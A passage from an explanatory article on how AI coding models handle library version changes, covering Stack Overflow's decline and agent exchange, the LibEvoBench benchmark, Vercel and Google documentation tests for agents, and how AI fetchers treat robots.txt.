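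The company has since made the free downloads harder to use for AI. In 2023, after volunteer moderators went on strike over its policies on AI-generated posts, it promised to keep providing the data. A year later, it began requiring a login to download the data and asked users to confirm that they would not train large language models on it. Older copies are still available, so these restrictions mainly affect recent posts.

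There are few new questions to restrict. At September's rate, a full year would bring about 11,600, fewer than the site received in two days at its peak. The licences therefore mostly cover old material, which is useful for explaining how programming works but doesn't cover library changes made after people mostly stopped asking questions there.

### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow responded to headlines about its decline with a post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated" (quoted in Slashdot, 2026). The company's senior vice president of community argued that people were mistaking a change in how developers reach knowledge for its loss. An answer that appears in a code editor may still have started as a post on the site. The company also pointed to its business products, which organise a customer's internal knowledge for employees and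 AI agents.

In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents reported visiting the site less often for simple questions. The company said developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check answers from AI. The survey may overstate this continued use, because it has previously recruited some respondents through Stack Overflow. It drew 30,903 responses, down from 89,184 in 2023.

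The reply makes a good case that the archive is still useful and that the business can survive, but neither point shows where future explanations will come from. If developers were asking more advanced questions in public, the monthly count of those questions should have risen, but the estimate based on Han and colleagues' shares suggests that it fell steeply too.

### An exchange for agents

The company's main attempt to collect new knowledge is Stack Overflow for Agents, which it launched as a beta on 10 June 2026. An agent with a problem is supposed to search the exchange before using computing time to solve it. If the agent finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and shows it to its human supervisor before publication. Other agents and developers then report whether the solution worked and under what conditions. Agents earn reputation for these checks rather than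 for writing posts.

Stack Overflow (2026) describes three kinds of post. A "Question" lists what an agent has tried and what is still blocking it. A "Blueprint" describes a design reusable in many systems. A "TIL" ("today I learned") records what was broken, what the agent tried, what worked and why, so it contains much the same information as a good human thread. The company also promotes the exchange to AI developers as a source of real failures and fixes for training and evaluating models.

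The human checks are a sensible precaution, but a supervisor who relies on an agent for a task may not be able to judge the agent's explanation. Reports from agents that tried a fix elsewhere should help more, if they tested it properly.

Many of the site's existing members did not welcome the idea. Velosa reported in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* that the announcement stood at minus 48 votes on the forum where members discuss the site. Mozilla.ai has an open-source rival to the exchange called cq, which InfoQ (2026) describes as having a similar goal. Mozilla.ai reported in *cq exchange* that the project had grown from 2 to more than 1,100 GitHub stars, which show developers' interest but not how often agents use it.

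There is little evidence that agents are using Stack Overflow's own exchange. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported that people were registering agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin. It gave no absolute numbers, and a registered agent may never post anything.

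## LibEvoBench, a test of what models know about library versions

Losing public questions would hurt models most when a library has just changed and they have little else to learn from. LibEvoBench, a benchmark from June 2026, measures how much models already know about such changes. Cipollone and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the software company JetBrains gave 13 models about 125,000 questions on 29 versions of the Python libraries NumPy, PyTorch and SciPy (a collection of scientific routines). All 13 models scored lower on functions that had changed than on those that had not, and the difference was largest for recent versions.

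### Earlier tests

Tests of this kind began to appear in 2024. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected code for more than 300 Python libraries and 2,000 versions. Models had to restore names removed from the code, given the library, its version and a description of the code's purpose. Accuracy fell for code from more recent releases, and stating the version barely helped. When GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, could see which libraries the program imported, it passed 71.2% of the single-name tests with the version and 71.0% without it.

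Wang and colleagues' study of deprecated calls was narrower. They tested whether models chose an old function or its replacement, using 145 such pairs from eight libraries. Only 9–23% of the completions used either function, and the rates they reported cover only those completions. They also tried a simple repair, in which a program replaced a deprecated name with the new one and had the model rewrite the rest of the call. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls from the open models, but it requires a list of deprecated names and their replacements.

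In *LibEvolutionEval* (2024), Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues tested code completion across years of changes to eight libraries and found that documentation for the right version can help. Cipollone and colleagues object that most of the test concerns functions that never changed.

These tests mostly compared a model's text with a reference answer. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) ran the code instead. It has 328 problems about changes in 26 libraries. Each problem specifies a library version and has hidden tests. One problem was to make a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The best models of the time solved 48–51% of the problems at the first attempt, although nearly all the versions were old enough to be in their training data. Writing and checking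 the problems took more than 350 hours, which explains why there are so few. An earlier GitChameleon had 116.

Cipollone and colleagues automated everything and did not run the code. Their benchmark is hundreds of times larger, but it can only check whether a model gives the right names.

### Finding out which function existed when

A line such as `numpy==1.26.4` in a Python project's requirements.txt pins the library to that exact version. Cipollone and colleagues read about 70,000 of these files from public GitHub repositories and selected the ten most widely used versions of each library. They dropped one version of SciPy because their tools could not process it. Many projects had pinned versions several years old, so a model that knew only the newest release would often be wrong.

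The pinned repositories supplied real code with a known library version. For each call, a program worked out the function's full name by checking the code against an installed copy of that version. For example, if a file imports `lstsq` from `numpy.linalg` and later calls `lstsq(a, b)`, the full name is `numpy.linalg.lstsq`. The search found about 1.4 million calls to PyTorch, 302,000 to NumPy and 24,000 to SciPy, and the researchers drew a much smaller sample from these.

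A function may have existed even if nobody in the sampled code called it, so Cipollone and colleagues combined two other sources for every version. The first is the machine-readable inventory that maintainers publish with their documentation, which lists the functions they mean the public to use. These inventories have gaps. For example, PyTorch has had `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but its documentation did not list it until version 2.4. The second source is the installed package, which contains everything that works, including functions that maintainers consider private.

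| Documentation inventory | Installed package | Verdict for that version |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the function | Contains it | Exists |
| Lists the function | Program cannot find it | Uncertain |
| Has never listed it | Contains it | Uncertain |
| Listed it earlier, then dropped it for good | Still contains it | Treated as removed |

Only 3.4% of the entries remained uncertain. The researchers then called a function, class or method stable if it existed with the same parameters in every version they covered, and evolving if maintainers had added it, removed it or changed its parameters. Evolving entries made up 33% to 71% of the total, depending on the library and the counting method.

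This makes change look more common than it is in everyday programming. Among the functions in the benchmark's real code, stable ones outnumbered evolving ones by about five to one. The true ratio is probably higher, because the sampling kept all evolving functions but only some of the stable ones.

### Three tasks and four kinds of prompt

| Task | What the model receives | What it must supply | Items |
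|---|---|---|---|
| API calling | Real code with a gap | The missing call | 29,667 |
| API identification | A module, a version and a description | The function's name | 39,665 |
| Signature recall | A function's full name and a version | Its parameters | 55,094 |

One identification item describes a function in the `scipy.fft` module of SciPy 1.7 that computes the inverse fast Hankel transform, and the model has to answer `ifht`. The score for this task is the share of names that match exactly. For signature recall, the score is F1, which combines the share of listed parameters that are correct with the share of correct parameters that the model listed.

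The calling task has four levels. In one item, the code prints "Compiling model ..." and breaks off after `model = torch.`, where the original programmer had called `torch.compile`.

- **L0** gives only the code around the gap.
- **L1** adds a description of the missing function, taken from its documentation, with the name and any mention of versions removed.
- **L2** also states the version, in a comment such as `# requires: torch==2.2`.
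- **L3** gives the function's name and the version but no description, so the model only has to supply the arguments.

For the first three levels, the score is again the share of names that match exactly. For L3, it is the share of the original call's parameters that the model included.

### The combined score

Cipollone and colleagues rank the models by a Software Evolution Understanding Score. They start with a model's score on stable functions, S, and on evolving functions, E, for one version of a library, and take the harmonic mean:

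B = 2SE / (S + E)

A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of two numbers than an ordinary average does. With 92 on stable functions and 50 on evolving ones, a model would get 64.8 instead of 71, so it could not hide a weakness on changed functions behind good results elsewhere. The full formula averages B over the versions and subtracts two penalties:

score = mean of B − ½ × (standard deviation of E across versions) − ½ × (rate of anachronistic errors)

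The first penalty lowers the score of a model that handles some versions much better than others. Anachronistic errors here are names from another version of the library. The final score is the average of twelve results, one for each of the four measures (L2, L3, identification and signature recall) on each of the three libraries.

GPT-5.4, the model with the highest score, averaged 92.0 on stable functions and 86.4 on evolving ones. The harmonic mean of these is 2 × 92.0 × 86.4 / 178.4, or about 89.1. Subtracting its penalties, 2.0 and 1.0 after halving, leaves 86.1. The reported score, 86.0, differs slightly because of rounding and because the harmonic mean is taken separately for each version, library and task before averaging.

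| Model | Stable | Evolving | Difference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 | 60.3 |
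| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |

The weights of one half are arbitrary, but the ranking stayed almost the same when Cipollone and colleagues tried 25 combinations, including no penalties at all. Small differences between neighbouring models are less reliable. For instance, when Sonnet 4.6 had a description or the function's name in the calling task, the scoring program could not extract a call from between 2.8% and 4.3% of its answers. The researchers attribute this to stray reasoning text, a formatting fault unrelated to library versions.

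### Where models lose accuracy

For old releases, the models did nearly as well on evolving functions as on stable ones. As the releases got newer, their scores stayed flat on stable functions but fell on evolving ones. On PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points in the oldest release to 24.8 in the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Sonnet 4.6.

Alibaba's three Qwen models share an architecture and a training corpus, so comparing them shows the effect of size. The largest scored much higher than the smallest on both kinds of function, but all three models' scores fell at almost the same rate from older to newer versions. A bigger model therefore learns more about a library from the same data but is no better at keeping up with the library's changes.

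Newer generations of models do better. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all scored about 71.6 on evolving functions, while GPT-5.4 scored 86.4, with about half the errors. GPT-5.5 did not improve further, scoring 86.1. Cipollone and colleagues call the decline structural and attribute it to training on many versions mixed together. That fits the Qwen results, but the jump at GPT-5.4 suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem with more recent data, better training or both. The benchmark results don't show which of these caused the improvement.

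An average over tasks also doesn't show which kind of knowledge a model lacks. Each figure below is the average of the three libraries' published results.

| Task | GPT-4.1, stable | GPT-4.1, evolving | GPT-5.5, stable | GPT-5.5, evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calling, with description | 80.2 | 72.6 | 91.3 | 87.6 |
| API identification | 82.5 | 66.1 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
| Signature recall | 85.5 | 67.6 | 95.7 | 84.9 |

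GPT-5.5 scores almost 11 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones when it has to list every parameter from memory, but less than 4 points lower when it has to choose a function in real code. On PyTorch, where the decline is otherwise steepest, the difference in real code is 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Several models did better on evolving NumPy functions than on stable ones when choosing functions in real code. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 on evolving functions and 75.8 on stable ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.3 and 65.9. Recalling a complete signature is difficult, and programmers rarely need to do it because most calls set only a few parameters. The combined score therefore probably overstates the problem for ordinary coding with the strongest models.

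### Naming the version

Cipollone and colleagues found no measurable gain from adding the library version in the calling task. On evolving PyTorch functions, the change from L1 to L2 was 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. If a model knew the history of each library, telling it the version should help it choose. They conclude that the models are "version-oblivious", and the earlier result from Wu and colleagues also suggests this.

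There may also have been few errors that a version number could correct. When models chose a function in L2, they almost never chose one from the wrong version. On evolving PyTorch functions, GPT-5.5 did so 0.4% of the time. It chose a wrong function that existed in that version 5.1% of the time and made up a name 3.7% of the time. A version number does not help a model that has confused two current functions or never learned the right name. The researchers did not publish the same breakdown for L1, so it is uncertain how many errors the version could have prevented.

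#### Anachronistic errors

Outdated parameters are more common than outdated function names. When models listed the parameters of PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 6.3% of GPT-5.5's answers and 12.2% of GPT-5.1's belonged to another version. When the models wrote a call to the function instead, the rates fell to 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for GPT-5.1. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models writing code supply only the parameters they are most confident about. Their code may then leave out a new option, but this usually does less damage than passing one that no longer exists.

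The researchers' conclusion attributes the decline to confusion between versions rather than invention, but an appendix describes this confusion as a secondary problem. The counts favour the appendix. When GPT-5.1 had to identify evolving PyTorch functions, it made up 34.2% of the names, and only 0.4% came from another version.

The true amount of confusion is probably somewhat higher than the count, because the benchmark treats a deprecated name as an ordinary wrong function if the documentation still lists it. For example, if a model wrote `np.trapz` in place of `np.trapezoid`, the benchmark could mark the answer wrong without recording that the model's knowledge was outdated.

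### Whether the models are merely out of date

The decline does not seem to come from training having ended before the newest releases came out. Cipollone and colleagues compared the release date of each version with the models' published knowledge cutoffs. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 has one in December 2025, all later than the newest version in the benchmark. These three models still did worse on evolving functions, increasingly so towards the newest releases.

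For models whose cutoffs fall within the range of versions, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Being trained before the newer versions came out therefore explains a large part of the decline in those models, but it can't explain the drop before the cutoff.

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the rest to the amount of code that used each version by the time of training. A release from a few months before the cutoff is in the corpus, but programmers have written little code with it yet. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a model's knowledge of a source can be much older than the model's official cutoff. It remains an inference, because nobody outside the companies can count the examples in their training data.

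The comparison with stable functions only partly supports this explanation. Stable functions come from the same releases, so the comparison rules out that questions about new releases are harder in general. But stable functions, by definition, have kept the same form through all the versions, so models have had years of examples to learn from. The evolving functions in a new release include some that have only just appeared, while those in an old release include some that were well established and disappeared later. The decline may therefore partly reflect the difference between new and established functions. Testing the same function before and after a change would show more clearly whether models mix up its versions.

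Either way, the relevant shortage is of recent examples. Wu and colleagues proposed giving code for new versions more weight in training, and labelling examples with the library version they use. LibEvoBench's method shows that such labels are feasible, since many repositories list their library versions in a file.

#### More time to reason

All the main results come from models that answered immediately. Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch tests on three models with extended reasoning, where a model works through a problem in text before answering. Reasoning raised scores, slightly more for evolving functions than for stable ones. For GPT-5.1, the difference between stable and evolving functions in the newest release shrank from 24.8 points to 21.7. But that difference still grew by 16.5 points from the oldest release to the newest, compared with 17.3 without reasoning. The version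 label became slightly more useful, adding between 1.7 and 2.8 points.

Reasoning can help a model use what it has learned, for example by ruling out a function that does a different job, but it can't supply a parameter name that isn't stored in the model's weights. Most of the decline seems to come from missing knowledge of this kind.

### What the added description does

The largest gain in the calling task came from the description in L1, which raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues present this as evidence that documentation helps models use the right function, but the description contains neither the function's name nor its parameters, and a filter removes anything that mentions a version. The description mainly specifies what the missing function should do, which is often unclear from the code alone because several functions could sensibly come next.

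The gain shows that models can recall a name once it is clear which one is needed. Testing whether current documentation would fix version errors would require giving the models the actual signature for the right version. Ashik and colleagues did that with older models, and many programs still failed to run, with wrong parameters causing about 27% of the failures. Having the models check their own code against the documentation raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 percentage points.

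### Models without tools

LibEvoBench tests only what is in a model's weights, although a coding agent can also search the web, read the installed library and run the code. Cipollone and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If it confidently writes an old call that still works, nothing prompts it to check.

LibEvoBench tested only one model, Sonnet 4.6, with a web-search tool. The model had time to reason on 16,444 calling items that named the PyTorch version, and it never searched. However, the instructions told it to output only the replacement text, and the task looked like code completion, where people expect an immediate answer. An agent working on a whole project has more reason to look things up, and it can learn from failed tests, which the benchmark did not provide.

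Misra and colleagues measured how much such a signal helps by showing models the error from a simple test, letting them revise their code and then scoring it on the hidden tests. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's from 44.2% to 68.0%. Retrieving documentation raised GPT-4.1's score to 58.5%. Some of the improvement was superficial, since the revised programs gained more on the simple tests, whose errors the models had been shown, than on the hidden ones. Even so, these older models repaired many version errors without any new training.

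LibEvoBench does not detect a changed default like the one in NumPy's `np.linalg.lstsq`, which running the code can also miss. It scores signatures by their parameter names and ignores default values, so remembering an old default would not lower a model's score.

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, a test that runs each program under an old and a new version of a library. To focus on difficult cases, it keeps only tasks on which a generated solution failed under at least one of the two versions, so its results would overstate how often version errors occur in ordinary work. LibEvoBench is also limited, because it cannot show how many of the wrong names it finds would break a program.

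### Popular libraries and public code

PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy are among the most heavily used Python libraries. Cipollone and colleagues found the same decline in three other popular libraries: the web framework Django, the machine-learning library Transformers and the networking library aiohttp. They tested only three models, and only on the identification and signature tasks. Training data contains far fewer examples of an obscure library or a young programming language, so a model may have learned neither the old version nor the new one well.

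The calling task uses code from public repositories, so some models may have seen the answers in training. This probably raised the scores but is unlikely to have caused the decline. If the decline came from models memorising more of the older repositories, their scores on stable functions in the same repositories should also have fallen for newer versions, but those scores stayed flat.

The 13 models are also no longer the newest. The jump from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 happened within one model family, so the June scores may already understate how well current models would do. But a newer model tested on the same 29 versions would have an easier task, because programmers have had more time to publish code that uses them. A fair test of whether models are catching up would have to add the latest releases each time. The automated pipeline makes that possible if enough public projects have pinned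 the new versions.

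## Next.js and current documentation for coding agents

LibEvoBench tested what models had learned about libraries in training, but a coding agent can also read documentation while it works. This could make up for gaps in training if the documentation matches the installed version and the agent opens it. Next.js, a framework for building websites in JavaScript or TypeScript, is a good test of both conditions because version 16 introduced features that models of the time had not learned.

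### Vercel's test

Vercel, the company that makes Next.js and hosts websites built with it, tested ways of supplying the missing knowledge. It published the results in late January 2026 in Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The tasks required features such as `'use cache'`, which marks code whose results Next.js may store and reuse, and `forbidden()`, which refuses access to a page. Vercel compared four setups:

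- The agent had no documentation.
- The agent had a skill, a folder of instructions and documentation that it could open if it judged them relevant.
- The agent had the same skill and an instruction to explore the project first and then open the skill.
- The project's AGENTS.md file contained an index of the documentation. AGENTS.md is a text file that many agents load at the start of every session.

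| Setup | Code built | Passed code checks | Passed tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Optional skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill with instruction | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the documentation was offered as an optional skill, the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. Adding an instruction to use the skill raised its use above 95%, but the results depended on the instruction's wording. When told only to open the skill, the agent wrote a correct page for the `'use cache'` task but missed a necessary change in the project's settings. When told to explore the project first, it wrote the page correctly and changed the settings.

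Vercel has a commercial interest in showing that agents can write good Next.js code. It also chose features that were missing from training data, so the 53% pass rate understates how well agents did at ordinary Next.js work. The test was probably small too. All the rates in the table are consistent with a set of 19 tasks. If that is the number, the optional skill's lower test score comes from a single task. An increase from 10 passes to 19 is too large to attribute to luck, but an agent with a true success rate of 85% would still pass all 19 about once in 20 tries.

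According to Vercel, the index helps because the agent doesn't have to decide whether to look something up. This is only partly right, because the 8-kilobyte index lists file names and the agent still has to open the files. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation over knowledge from training. The optional skill had no such instruction, so the test does not separate the effect of the index from that of the instruction.

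### From the installed version to working code

An agent with access to documentation can work through a version change like this:

1. It finds the installed version. A project's settings may allow a range of versions, so the installed copy is the more reliable place to look.
2. It finds the documentation for that version. Vercel's original tool downloaded the matching pages to a folder and wrote their index into AGENTS.md.
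3. It opens the relevant page, which places the text in its context.
4. It writes the code.
5. It builds the project and runs the tests.
6. It reads any error and revises the code, going back to the documentation if necessary.

Next.js has since made the first two steps almost automatic. Next.js (2026) announced on 18 March that new projects would include an AGENTS.md file by default. The file points to documentation inside the installed package, so agents can read it without a web request, and upgrading the framework also updates the documentation. According to Next.js, since version 16.3 the development server has added this pointer to existing projects when it detects a coding agent. The inserted text begins with the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know".

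Agents do not always follow the whole procedure. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that agents read or wrote documentation in 63% of 380 Claude Code sessions and 37% of 43 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It did not observe them checking their results afterwards.

#### What a failed build reveals

Suppose an agent writes `cookies().get('theme')` to read a visitor's colour preference. This was correct in Next.js 14, but in version 16 `cookies()` is asynchronous, so the code has to wait for its result with `(await cookies()).get('theme')`. In a TypeScript project, the build checks types, so it fails and reports the faulty line. In plain JavaScript, the error may not appear until someone opens the page.

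Other outdated code still builds and runs. Next.js 16 renamed the file `middleware.ts` to `proxy.ts`, but the old name still works and only produces a warning. A changed default may not produce even a warning. Next.js 15 stopped storing the results of `fetch` requests by default, so some pages written for version 14 now request their data more often. The only symptom may be a slower site or a larger hosting bill.

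Vercel's results suggest that checking only whether code builds misses most failures. Assuming there were 19 tasks, nine failed without documentation. Three of those failed to build, and the other six built but failed the code checks or the tests. Next.js now adds a menu of possible fixes to some build errors, with links to pages written for agents, but the menu helps only when there is an error. A test of the site's behaviour can catch a change that causes no error, if someone thought to write one. Otherwise the agent has to read about the change before it writes the code, which is the main advantage of documentation over trial and error.

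### Independent tests

The closest independent tests support parts of Vercel's result. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 84 tasks from several fields, along with skills that other researchers had written for them. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 35% of the tasks. With the right skills available, it opened all of them in only 49% of runs but still passed 51.2%. Telling it to open them all raised the pass rate to 55.4%, while adding unrelated skills lowered it to 43.5%. Agents therefore leave useful material unopened outside Vercel's test too, though here having optional skills was much better than having none.

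AGENTS.md files generally help much less than Vercel's index did. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects. Files written by a project's own developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Files generated by models lowered it slightly and raised costs by more than 20%. Both kinds mostly repeated what the agent could learn by reading the project. In another test on real code changes, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no effect because agents failed from a lack of programming skill rather than a lack of knowledge about the project.

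Two other studies help explain the difference. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a description helped an agent only when it contained something the code did not show, such as a rule the program was supposed to follow. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tested agents on the APIs of online services and found that relevant documentation raised the pass rate by 7 points on average. The documentation seemed most useful for functions that the file-storage service Box introduced in July 2025, after training had ended for most of the models. The benefit was uneven, and Claude Haiku did 11.9 points worse on calendar tasks with the documentation. Vercel's tasks were close to the best case for documentation because they depended on facts that neither the model nor the project contained.

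### Google's test of its Gemini API skill

Google had a similar problem with its Gemini models. Programs usually send requests to the Gemini API through a library called an SDK (software development kit). The models did not know about the current SDKs and kept using older ones that Google had replaced. In March 2026, *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) tested a skill that described the current models and SDKs, gave short examples and linked to the full documentation.

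Schmid and McDonald tested the models on 117 requests for Python or TypeScript code. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded on 33 (28.2%) without the Gemini API Agent Skill and 113 (96.6%) with it, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Two slightly older models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, succeeded on only 6.8% without the skill and also improved greatly with it. The Gemini 2.5 models improved much less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning.

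Google also ran this test, with an easier standard for success than Vercel's. An answer failed only if it used an old SDK, so a program that called the right library could pass even if it didn't work. The result is good evidence that a short text can correct a model's choice of library, but weak evidence about the rest of the program. Google's skill probably also worked better than Vercel's because the requests were so clearly about Gemini that the model could hardly miss that the skill was relevant.

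### Newer agents

Next.js now publishes regular results for agents with and without its AGENTS.md file. In early November 2026, its leaderboard showed five current agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT 6.1 Terra, passing every task both with and without the file. Older agents had gained much more from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested in April, scored 43% without the file and 75% with it.

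The scoring is lenient because an agent passes a task if any of four attempts succeeds. The documentation column adds tasks that agents passed only with documentation to those they passed without it, so it apparently could not show any harm from the documentation. Scores for retired agents are too low because the leaderboard counts newer tasks they never attempted as failures. Still, the best agents' perfect scores without AGENTS.md show that they no longer need it for these tasks. They may have learned the features in training, or they may have found the documentation or source code on their own.

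Nuxt, another web framework, has a similar leaderboard. On 5 December 2026, its *AI Agent Evaluations* listed eight of eleven agents at 97–100%, but did not compare results with and without documentation. The makers of each framework chose the tasks for their own leaderboard. The next major release will be a better test of whether agents can handle new features without an explicit pointer.

### llms.txt and documentation servers

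Agents can also read documentation on the web. An llms.txt file lists links to a site's documentation pages, so an agent can find the right page without working through menus. Sites often add plain-text versions of the pages, because the navigation and scripts in ordinary web pages take up space in an agent's context. Next.js provides both, along with a single file containing all its documentation.

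A documentation server is a program that agents can query directly. Google offers one for Gemini with functions to search the documentation and read a full page. Context7, a similar service, covers many libraries. These tools give an agent recent pages without anyone copying them into the project, but the agent still has to query the tools and ask for the right version.

### Outdated and insufficient documentation

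An agent that finds old material may trust it. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, using 17 functions whose parameters had changed, drawn from five Python projects. Two small models had to complete code that called each function. They received the current version of the function, the version from just before the change, both or neither, without being told which version was current.

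| Code supplied | Correct, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Outdated call | Correct, GPT-4.1-mini | Outdated call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 17 of 17 | 0 | 15 of 17 | 0 |
| Old version | 0 of 17 | 15 | 1 of 17 | 13 |
| Neither | 1 of 17 | 0 | 1 of 17 | 0 |

In most of the outdated calls, the model left out an argument that the current function required. For example, it gave the function `chop_cells` two arguments instead of three. Giving the models old code led to clearly fewer correct answers than giving them current code, but about as many as giving them no code. The models mostly wrote calls that matched neither version when they had no code, and plausible calls to an outdated version of the function when they had old code.

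Supplying both versions cut the outdated calls to four or five out of 17, whichever version came first. In earlier trials, strong models could also ignore old material when the task named the intended version. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but it takes little effort to label retrieved code with its version and make sure the current version is included.

Skills can go out of date too. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update Google's skill by hand, so old copies could eventually do more harm than good. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, from the website-building company Wix, compared skills with ordinary documentation. Correcting the documentation raised completion of one group of tasks from 67% to 87%. In a comparison with skills, agents using the corrected documentation completed 85% of tasks, and agents using only skills completed 78%. One skill's code lacked a necessary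 `export` statement, and the agent tried several fixes before the project would build. The agents judged their own success, so the completion rates are less reliable than the token counts and times that Wix also recorded.

#### VersionExec

Even documentation for the right version may not help much. VersionExec, the test from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* that runs programs under old and new library versions, has 316 tasks with 13 Python libraries. These are the shares of first answers from Kimi K2.5, the strongest of three models tested, that worked:

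| Information supplied | Old versions | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Library name and version | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Official documentation | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| Source code of the installed library | 37.7% | 46.3% |

On the new versions, Kimi did slightly worse with documentation than with the task alone. Naming the version helped it more than documentation did, whereas models in LibEvoBench gained almost nothing from a version number. Some of these small differences may be due to chance, but retrieving parts of the library's source code gave the best result for all three models on both sets of versions.

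One task in VersionExec required a chart with an old version of Seaborn. GPT-OSS-120B failed when given the official documentation because it called `histplot`, which that version did not have. It passed when given parts of the source code, using the older `distplot` instead. A coding agent would have seen the error from `histplot` and could have tried again, but VersionExec did not let models revise their answers. Its results therefore understate how much documentation can help a model that also sees error messages.

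However, an agent that only checked whether its program ran without crashing would have missed many of the failures. Assertion errors, which usually mean that the code ran but a test found the wrong result, made up 413 of the 737 recorded errors with no extra information and 424 of the 732 with documentation. Many of them were probably ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to versions.

### Blocking crawlers and blocking agents

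Unless the documentation is already on the programmer's computer, an agent has to fetch it during the task. A site that blocks all bots therefore prevents both training on its pages and agents from reading about changes missing from their models' training data. More than a quarter of the most popular sites have a robots.txt rule against all bots.

A site can treat the two uses differently if the AI company gives its programs different names. Anthropic uses ClaudeBot to collect training data and Claude-User to fetch pages for someone who has asked a question. A documentation site could publish these rules:

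```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Claude-User
Allow: /
```

Anyone can copy a program's name, so a site owner who wants certainty has to check the network address or a cryptographic signature. AI companies differ in whether their programs check robots.txt. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up test sites and recorded how AI search services requested their pages. Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The test sites allowed every visitor, so this does not prove that Claude-User would obey a refusal, though Anthropic says it would. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's equivalent, never requested the file. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply because a person starts each request.

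The service from xAI, the company behind Grok, was harder to recognise. It identified itself as an ordinary browser, so a site could not allow or block it by name. It typically sent six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks.

A robots.txt rule against all bots could therefore stop Claude from reading a page that ChatGPT and Grok can still read. Blocks that test the visitor's browser are likely to affect more services. None of the services that Chen and colleagues tested could read text that appears only after a page runs JavaScript, so they would probably fail Anubis's puzzle. Even without a block, they would be unable to read documentation that needs JavaScript to display its text.

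The services also reuse stored copies, so an answer can reflect an old version of a page for between 30 minutes and more than a day. This delay is small compared with months of missing training data. Stored errors cause more trouble, because a page that failed to load once can stay unavailable to users after the site has fixed the problem. Chen and colleagues studied search services rather than coding agents, which can also download pages with ordinary programs on the user's computer.

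#### Why framework makers welcome agents

Unlike publishers who fear losing visitors to AI answers, framework makers mostly want people to use their software, whether or not they visit the documentation site. Vercel earns money from hosting websites, and Google earns it from calls to Gemini. If an agent writes code that calls a discontinued model, Google may lose a customer or have to help fix the program. The Next.js team attributes an increasing share of the framework's growth to code people write through agents, and Wix expects agents to become the main readers of developer documentation.

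Companies with these incentives will probably keep their documentation open to agents even if they object to training. Agents are more likely to lose access to documentation for libraries whose volunteers cannot afford heavy automated traffic, and to explanations on independent sites that depend on visitors. A library can still include documentation in its package, as Next.js does, and an agent can read the source code of most installed Python and JavaScript libraries without visiting a website. But source code often doesn't explain why a default changed or how to adapt an older project.

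## ReCode and retraining a model after a library changes

An agent that relies on documentation has to find and read it again for every task. The alternative is to change the model's weights by training on examples of the new function, editing a few weights directly, or continuing pretraining on newer text. Small models have learned individual changes this way, but their other abilities often got worse.

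### Invented changes to real functions

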